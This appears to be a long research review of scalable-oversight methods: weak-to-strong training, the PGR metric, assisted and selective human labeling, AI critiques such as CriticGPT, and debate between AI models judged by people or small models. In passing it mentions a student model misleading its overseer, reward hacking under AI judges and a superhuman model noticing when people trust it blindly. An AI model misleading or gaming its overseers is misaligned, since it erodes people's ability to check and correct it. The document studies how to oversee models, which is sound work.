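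The research group EleutherAI suggests thinking of weak-to-strong training as a competition between two explanations of the labels, the supervisor's rules of thumb and the truth. The rules of thumb fit the labels better, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. On this view, imitation saliency is a problem because a model pretrained on human writing may also start with a high prior on human misconceptions.

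In one proposal by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a person splits a task into parts and delegates them to a language model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the two together. The researchers suggest adding noise to the labels, in the hope that the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of its supervisors. Burns and colleagues had already tried adding noise to a small model's labels. The stronger models trained on those labels imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

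### Errors that depend on the student

An overseer's errors can depend on the student even if the two never communicate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine language models judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

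This can't happen in a standard weak-to-strong experiment, because the items come from an existing dataset, but it can happen whenever the overseer rates what the student has produced. A student may also mislead its overseer outright, which violates the premise more seriously.

Assistance can make the labeler's errors overlap with the student's. In Sang and colleagues' experiment, the model that supplied the background knowledge was an untrained copy of the student's base model. If such an assistant gets a fact wrong, the labeler may adopt an error that the student is already inclined to make and can't correct. Help from a different model reduces this risk but may not remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers.

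### Labels that come during training

Elasky and colleagues observe that human labels are expensive and often collected offline, separately from the training run. For such a dataset, the premise that preference labels exist before training starts is true. It stops being true when overseers rate new outputs as the student improves, or when they change a rule and go back to old cases, as the refund reviewer did.

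When a judge scores the student throughout training, a single number can't describe its accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracked a deliberately weakened AI judge during training and found that its verdicts remained more accurate with each additional turn of debate. Measuring the judge's accuracy only before training would not have revealed this.

The argument for the fixed labeler therefore holds fully only when people rate an archive of responses that the student did not write, any AI help comes from a model unrelated to the student, and training starts after the rating is finished. This arrangement is common, and it lets researchers save the labels and ignore how people made them. They should still train on those labels rather than on labels from an equally accurate small model.

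### Comparing PGR across supervisors

PGR can fall even when a better supervisor produces a better student, so it can be a misleading measure of how much assistance helps. The figures below are invented.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Assisted | 75% | 82% | 90% | 7/15 = 0.47 |

Anyone who compared only the two PGRs would conclude that assistance had made things slightly worse, although the student is seven points more accurate.

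The amount of improvement needed to keep PGR steady is easy to work out. Write *w* for the supervisor's accuracy, *c* for the ceiling and *p* for PGR. The student's accuracy is then

s = w + p(c − w) = (1 − p)w + pc

With a fixed ceiling, PGR stays at p only if the student gains 1 − p points for every point the supervisor gains. At a PGR of 0.50, if the supervisor improves by 15 points, the student has to improve by 7.5. The student in the table gained only 7, so PGR fell.

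In Sang and colleagues' experiment, the student gained about 0.3 points for each point the labeler gained. By the same formula, PGR rose if it started above 0.7 and fell otherwise. With the same labels and the same two students, PGR would have risen from 0.77 to 0.82 if the ceiling were 87%, but fallen from 0.55 to 0.49 if the ceiling were 95%.

PGR also becomes less precise as assistance improves, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling narrows. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by about 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and by about 0.07 when it is 15 points.

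The ceiling may not be a true maximum either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, strong models trained on correct labels averaged 86.3% accuracy. The researchers estimate that a student could reach 89.2% if it also learned everything that only the weak supervisor knew. An assisted expert could presumably contribute more knowledge than a small model did, and PGR could then exceed 1.

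PGR is suited to comparing two training methods that use the same labels and student, but comparing two supervisors also requires the absolute figures.

### Existence, ranking and level

How much the simplification matters also depends on what the experiment is meant to show. A weak-to-strong experiment can support a claim that the effect exists (students can outperform their supervisors), a claim about ranking (one training method beats another), or a claim about level (a student supervised this way will be right 82% of the time).

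Claims that weak-to-strong generalization exists are the least sensitive to the labeler's accuracy. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found the effect on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Since the effect appears with such different models and tasks, it probably doesn't depend on exactly how accurate the labeler is.

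Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends on the structure of the labeler's errors, as the near-zero PGR with the verdict in the prompt shows. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes a more natural way for this advantage to disappear. A spurious correlation is a clue that goes with the right answer in most of the data but not in a minority of cases. If that minority makes up 40% of the data the supervisor learned from but only 10% of the data it labels, the student may do no better than its supervisor. An assisted human who no longer makes slips but relies on a misleading clue might be this kind of labeler.

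Rankings of training methods are more fragile, because they can change with the accuracy of the labels. Burns and colleagues found that training students only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. If assistance raised people's accuracy from 60% to 75%, this method could stop being useful.

The best choice of loss function, the formula that scores how far the student's prediction is from the label, also depends on how noisy the labels are. Yao and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to weak labels and compared several loss functions. One based on the Hellinger distance was the most robust with 10% to 40% noise, while two others consistently improved on the standard loss at 50%.

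The size of the models matters too. The confidence loss that worked well for GPT-4 beat the standard loss on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant, and none of the group's other changes helped consistently. After its experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was now finding metrics, data and models that AI agents can use to improve a method without overfitting to them. That seems right, but the list should also include the choice of supervisor. Before recommending a method for human oversight, researchers should at least check that it still outperforms the alternatives when the labels are more accurate and when the errors are systematic.

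Claims about the student's final accuracy are the most sensitive to replacing an assisted human with a small model. That accuracy depends on how accurate the labels are, the pattern of errors in them, and any influence the student has on its overseer. Experimenters can choose a small model to match the assisted human's label accuracy, but it would match the other two factors only by chance.

Researchers also cannot verify a prediction about level on the tasks where it matters most, because they have no correct answers for those tasks. EleutherAI concludes that someone still has to check that the model generalized as intended, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Leike calls relying on weak-to-strong training without such a check a "leap of faith", and adds that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap.

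## Time, tools, declining to answer and AI critiques

An overseer can make fewer labeling mistakes by spending longer on each item, using tools such as a search engine, skipping items they are unsure about, or getting help from an AI system. These methods remove different mistakes, and a small model can use some of them more easily than others.

### Time and tools

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts had written to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting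 mistakes they identified in retrospect. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

The non-experts' score is low partly by design. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the GPQA team's hope that the difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Such experiments need questions that non-experts can't answer alone. The human figures are now mainly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The questions no longer suit sandwiching with the best models, because experts would have almost nothing to correct.

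Web research seems to have helped more in another experiment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had ten freelancers research 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban, without AI help. They averaged 73%, compared with 55% for online recruits who answered questions from the same four subjects without research. This comparison is rough because the two groups were recruited differently and there were only ten freelancers, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

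Time and tools seem to help least when people don't know what to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code in which other programmers had planted bugs. The reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per example, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries.

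Web research can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In a larger group of 106 freelancers, Recchia and colleagues showed each person GPT-4's answer first and told them that such answers were usually but not always correct. After about 20 minutes of web research per question, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Participants may have treated support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. This matters for oversight because people who rate a model's work normally start from the model's answer.

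Extra reasoning can make a model more accurate too. Bowman and colleagues had an assistant with 52 billion parameters reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that a preference model scored highest. This raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 66.9% on questions about short stories, and from 61.9% to 65.6% on exam questions. But it also made the assistant's confidence less informative, as the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 7 to 17 points on the stories and from 4 to 16 on the exams.

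A model can also do better than people when both can search the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained an AI rater to check sentences from chatbot responses. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual crowd workers who did their own online research were right 75.1% of the time.

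Models can also search badly, in a way that resembles the freelancers' mistake. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test of six models on difficult research questions. Without tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave them a search engine but removed every document that supported the correct answer, and the figure fell to 6.2%. A careful searcher who found nothing useful would fall back on what they already believed. In a related analysis, more than half of the models' queries came from their own guesses rather than anything they had read.

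Researchers can give a small model time and tools, and it may share some human failures, but it is harder to give it a good researcher's judgment. Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two best participants had researched questions, but it did no better than when they asked it directly. They also tried splitting an AI answer into separate facts and searching for each one, which didn't improve results either.

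People can use a search engine to fix a forgotten fact more easily than a misunderstanding of the subject. The errors left in their labels are therefore probably more often systematic, the kind that student models copy. A small model with the same accuracy wouldn't reproduce those errors.

### Declining to answer

Selective labeling means that a supervisor labels only the items on which it is confident enough. The share of items that get a label is called the coverage. Writing *c* for coverage, the supervisor's accuracy splits into two parts:

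accuracy on all items = c × accuracy on kept items + (1 − c) × accuracy on dropped items

Declining helps if the supervisor is less accurate on the items it drops, so its confidence has to say something about its accuracy.

This was true of Jain and colleagues' AI rater. Its confidence was the share of its runs that agreed on the verdict. This share was 62% or less on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and the rater was right on only 60.5% of those. It follows that it was right on about 92% of the others. The researchers also had people label the doubtful sentences, first on their own and later with the evidence the AI rater had found.

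| Who labels the 280 doubtful sentences | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater | 100% | 87.7% |
| Nobody | 85% | about 92% |
| People, by majority vote | 100% | 89.3% |
| People with the AI rater's evidence, by majority vote | 100% | 91.3% |

Leaving out the doubtful sentences gives the most accurate labels, but it removes about 170 correct labels along with 110 wrong ones and leaves the student with no supervision on the hardest cases. Passing those cases to people keeps them in the dataset but makes the labels slightly less accurate.

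Weak-to-strong researchers have built more elaborate methods for choosing which labels to use, and the supervisor usually doesn't make the choice. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) leaves it to the student, which is trained on datasets with known answers to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

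With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the results on three of the original language tasks were:

| Task | Student with plain fine-tuning | Student with selective labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 88.1% (PGR 0.45) | 90.6% (PGR 0.71) | 93.4% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 80.9% (PGR 0.18) | 83.4% (PGR 0.41) | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning about stories | 81.4% (PGR 0.21) | 83.9% (PGR 0.45) | 89.7% |

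The student's self-knowledge explains only part of the gain. Without that component, accuracy on the science questions was still 89.9%, so most of the gain there had other causes, but almost all of the gain on the questions about stories disappeared.

Letting the student decide when to ignore its supervisor is risky, because a student that is confidently wrong then goes uncorrected. This may be acceptable for science questions, but much less so when the label expresses what the supervisor wants, because the student can't infer that from its knowledge of the world.

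The network in *Trust Functions*, which reads the weak model's internal activations, avoids this problem because the student has no say. The labels it kept were 98% correct on general-knowledge questions and 95% correct on chess puzzles, but only 69% correct on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In one of the general-knowledge comparisons, the weak model had one billion parameters and scored 43.1%, and the student had 13 billion:

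| How the researchers chose the training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% |
| Weak labels the network trusted most | 80.9% |
| The same number of correct labels | 81.2% |

Selecting labels by the weak model's own confidence was hardly better than selecting them at random here, but a separate network could use the model's activations to predict its mistakes well. That network has to learn from examples with known answers, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For tasks beyond human judgment, researchers would have to train it on easier tasks and hope that it still works on the harder ones.

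An overseer who knows when they are unsure can decline to answer without needing an answer key or a second network. But people aren't very good at recognizing when they are unsure. In Recchia and colleagues' online experiment, unaided participants were right 55% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing.

Even with help from an AI system, people may not be able to tell which questions to decline. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, four people with an AI assistant answered 100 exam questions, and the researchers combined their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote was correct on 78 questions. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Declining the other 16 questions would have removed only about 6 of the 22 errors.

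Most experiments also give people little reason to decline. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Jain and colleagues let raters answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as a mistake. People might decline more usefully if researchers asked them to and sent the difficult cases elsewhere.

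An overseer who can't give a full answer can sometimes give a partial one instead of declining. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any one expert, and uses "complementary" labels, which mark a particular answer as wrong. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still rule out heart disease. Such labels are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A correct AI answer never matches the ruled-out option, and a wrong one matches it a third of the time. If 10% of the AI system's answers match, about 30% are wrong. In practice specialists don't rule out options at random, so the estimate depends on who sees which cases.

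A fixed labeler can decline to label items it doubts, but it can't re-examine them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, replacing the AI rater's doubtful verdicts with human ones raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, though only 15% of the sentences were affected. The gain would be larger on tasks with more doubtful cases, if someone can judge those cases better than the AI rater.

### AI critiques

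A critique points out a possible flaw in an answer, and the overseer decides whether the flaw is real. In an early test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of some aspect of a text. In half of the conditions, people also saw eight critiques written by a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

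Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. People with critiques found it 45% of the time, and people without them 27% of the time (each give or take about 5 points). The critiques hardly changed how long the work took. People with critiques were stricter about summaries written by the model. They found a flaw in 78% of them, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

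The critiques also led people to report more flaws that weren't there. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of reported flaws to be valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without. But people reported more flaws when they had critiques, so the number of invalid reports rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The researchers found signs that the model could sometimes detect a bad summary without being able to identify what was wrong with it.

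Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried critiques on code from ChatGPT's training data. They trained a model called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, mostly on examples with planted bugs:

1. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bugs were.
3. A reward model learned to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT trained to score well with it.

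CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But both models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When the researchers pushed CriticGPT to list more problems, it reported more real bugs and more nonexistent ones.

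The researchers then gave human reviewers CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The resulting reviews were substantially more thorough than reviews by people alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's critiques but contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

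In an often-cited result from the paper, people reviewed ChatGPT responses that a first person had rated "flawless" but in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of these, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" responses without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Because the first group contained only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, the difference reflects both CriticGPT's ability to pick out suspicious responses and its ability to help people see what is wrong with them.

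Neither of these studies measured whether critiques improve a model trained on the resulting labels. Saunders and colleagues first had people compare answers, the usual way developers collect such labels, but found this harder to work with than asking for flaws. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that critics might also introduce new consistent biases. A critic that repeatedly invents the same kind of bug could make the labels more accurate overall but worse for training the student.

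Researchers can easily add critiques to a small model's prompt, but the model must then reject the false ones, as the human reviewers did, and it may not be able to. Saunders and colleagues found that small models gained little or nothing from critiques when revising their own summaries, and the four-billion-parameter judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from a critic. A small model with a critic may therefore understate how much the critic would help a person. A small model that matches the accuracy of an assisted person avoids this problem, but its labels won't reflect the bugs that the critic invents or misses.

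### AI assistants

An overseer can also ask an AI system for an answer and then question it. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people did this on two tasks. The first was answering exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects, from a collection called MMLU. The second was answering questions about short stories of around 5,000 words within five minutes, which was not enough time to read the story. The 52-billion-parameter assistant had the story's text and could find relevant passages.

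| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants worked out several ways to check the assistant. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation between questions so that it couldn't repeat itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

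The researchers told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight. This probably had little effect on the results, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the questions to the second. The researchers also excluded one of the five people in each of the two groups, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so weren't really non-experts for the task. Excluding them was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, but it made cases in which the assistant didn't help harder to see.

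People may have gained less from questioning the assistant than it seems. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggested that some of the improvement could be explained more simply, by people answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the assistant's answer.

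A rough calculation supports this. People scored 57.2% alone with four options to choose from, which corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The assistant, when asked directly, was also right 57.2% of the time. If people had answered from knowledge where they could and copied the assistant everywhere else, they would have scored

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

They actually scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know, and that the assistant does equally well on the other questions. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high, but it still shows that people could get this result without much skill at cross-examination. Two fixed labelers could follow the same rule, with the second answering whenever the first is unsure. The explanation fits the story questions less well, because people could check what the assistant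 said against the text.

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they knew little about. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of the four right. People got 55% right before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards, but they would have got 75% by always copying its answer.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, often by getting it to contradict itself or by piecing together the right answer from what it told them. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have got about 100 questions wrong that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Seeing arguments for both options helped people when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

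The 106 freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were no more accurate than GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also received its suggestions about what to investigate. The ten freelancers without any AI help also scored 73%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### When over-reliance cancels the gain

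Jain and colleagues gave crowd workers different parts of an AI rater's output. On the 280 sentences where the rater was least confident, seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These people did better than unaided people when the rater's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

Also showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts had a larger effect, both good and bad. When the AI rater was right, people were right up to 86% of the time. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI system.

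Whether over-reliance cancels the gain depends on how often the AI system is right. Suppose it is right in a share *r* of cases, that its advice adds *g* points to people's accuracy in those cases, and that it costs them *l* points in the others. Then

net gain = r × g − (1 − r) × l

On the doubtful sentences, the AI rater was right about 60% of the time, and its full output raised people's accuracy by as much as 15 points when it was right. The gain disappears if people lose about 22 points when it is wrong. If the same advice were right 90% of the time, people would have to lose more than 130 points to cancel the gain, which is impossible. So over-reliance can cancel the gain on hard cases but not on easy ones.

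This also explains why a person working with an AI system can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which combinations of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system when the AI system was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

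Splitting the work can avoid this, as Jain and colleagues' result of 91.3% shows. Their AI rater decided the cases it was confident about, and people judged the rest after seeing its evidence but not its verdicts. But the evidence may have contributed less than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the unaided condition after the raters had practised more, the combined result was 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer helped people on the doubtful cases, and showing them the verdicts made the results worse.

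An overseer who accepts every verdict from an AI assistant gives the same labels as the assistant. If the assistant's parameters are fixed and it works independently of the student, this overseer is a fixed labeler. The right stand-in for this overseer is the assistant itself, because a small model with the same accuracy may make different mistakes. Researchers can test for this kind of deference by measuring how often assisted people disagree with the assistant and how often they are right when they do. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who went against GPT-3.5's direct answer were right in only about 72 of 175 cases, so their independent judgment made the labels worse.

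## Debate before human judges and before small-model judges

An overseer who consults a single AI assistant hears only one side, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiment people grew more confident in that side even when it was wrong. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer, and the overseer judges between them.

### How consultancy and debate work

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. In the standard version of both, the question has two candidate answers, one right and one wrong.

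Consultancy goes like this:

1. The researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is the wrong one half of the time.
2. The consultant argues for it over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge may ask questions.
3. The judge picks an answer.

A debate has the same length but two speakers:

1. The researchers assign each answer to one of two equally capable debaters.
2. The debaters argue for their answers, and each can respond to what the other said in earlier rounds.
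3. The judge picks an answer, and the debater who argued for it wins.

A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. A judge can't do the same in a debate, because the debaters contradict each other. The judge needs a reason to prefer one of them, and the debater with the right answer has an incentive to provide it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In their version, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, and each learns to win. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who expects a capable opponent should learn to open with a true answer, even on questions the judge could not answer alone. They treat the claim as an empirical question.

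In the example of the shop's refund code, a reviewer could read all 400 lines of the change without noticing the voucher problem. An opponent who wants to win can name one order, paid partly with a voucher, on which the new code refunds too much, and the reviewer then has to run only that case. The agent that wrote the code can dispute the case, for instance by arguing that the shop doesn't accept such orders, and the disagreement narrows to that point. The reviewer never has to weigh all the other arguments for or against the change. Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument, and under Irving and colleagues' rules a debater who abandons one line for another loses.

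### One error in 1,024 steps

Suppose an AI system derives a result in 1,024 steps, and one step is wrong. A judge who has time to check one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of finding the error. For an even chance, the judge would have to check 512 steps.

Irving and colleagues describe a debate that finds the error much faster. The first debater, Alice, states the result after step 512 as well as the final result. Her opponent, Bob, says which half contains the error. Alice then states the result in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and each round halves the part in dispute:

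1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, the judge checks the one remaining step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. If Bob misled the judge about where the error was, the step is correct and Alice wins.

Narrowing the dispute also limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. Someone who misjudges 1% of steps and checks all 1,024 will make about ten mistakes on average. A debate judge with the same error rate checks only one step, so has a 1% chance of making a mistake.

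Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a version without the ten rounds. Alice writes out the whole computation, and Bob points to one faulty operation. If the computation consists of 1,024 simple logical operations with two inputs each, the judge reads ten bits to learn which operation Bob means, one bit for its output and two for its inputs. In general, a computation with *s* operations requires at most

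log₂(s) + 3

bits, so a computation 1,024 times as long costs the judge only ten more. 

Both versions require an opponent who can find the error and a judge who can check one step. The opponent may fail if the faulty argument is convincing but very hard to refute, which theorists call the obfuscated-arguments problem. The judge needs hardly any ability to adapt because the debaters have already adapted the material to the case, so a fixed labeler could check the last step in one pass.

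### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a limited judge could achieve with perfect debaters. They replace the human with an algorithm H that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The range of solvable problems grows with the number of statements:

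| What H receives | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| Only the question | P: problems that a computer can solve quickly |
| One supporting statement | NP: problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, given the right evidence |
| A statement and an opponent's reply | Σ₂P: a further level up |
| As many alternating statements as a polynomial in the question's length allows | PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

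In the last case, the answer is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H says yes. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the right answer. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

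The theorem makes several assumptions that don't hold for real debates:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- The judge applies its rule without error, and the theorem allows a different judge for each problem. 
- The debate can go on for as long as the problem requires.

Training would also have to find this perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the first assumption, so that the debater with the correct answer can expect to win even with limited computation.

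The assumption about the judge is the hardest to relax when the judge is a person. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the result. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

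Their one experiment used a fixed judge. They trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels of the ink, then froze it. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, one of them wrong, and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge was right on 59.4% of images with random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels and only two after a debate, but the researchers counted a debate as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the debater arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to commit to it in advance, accuracy after a debate was only 74.4%.

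This judge had fixed parameters and worked in a single pass, so debate can help without a judge that learns or asks questions. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly evenly, but in debates the lies that succeeded were mostly about eights and nines. Debaters could reveal only ink, so an honest debater could not show a gap to prove that a digit wasn't an 8. Debate made the judge more accurate, but its remaining errors were more systematic, and a student is likely to copy systematic errors.

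### Early experiments with hidden texts

For several years it was hard to find AI systems that reasoned better than people, so researchers gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, usually by letting them read and quote a long text that the judge couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, very short debates of this kind didn't help in 2022, but in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy.

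Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges and with model judges. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% without them, while model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Debate added 28 percentage points in both cases. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

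These results may show mainly that debaters are good at finding quotations. When the judge can read the text too, the advantage of debate shrinks. Kenton and colleagues included tasks on which the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no information the judge lacked. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge model for the answer, and it sometimes reduced the accuracy of judges that were much weaker than the debaters. They suggested that judging a debate may be unlike the tasks seen by models trained to answer questions directly.

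### People and models as judges of the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

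The 507 human participants took part in five experiments, and each judged only one case. They first said which of two general claims they believed, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Then they chose between the specific statements, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The main results come from 172 of these people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
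|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 changed their answer, compared with only 4 of the 38 who were right, so people were not just guessing again. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

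However, the final accuracy is low. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, and 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better. The participants started below 50% because the false statements were plausible and about half of the participants held the false general belief. Those who held it improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement after the debate.

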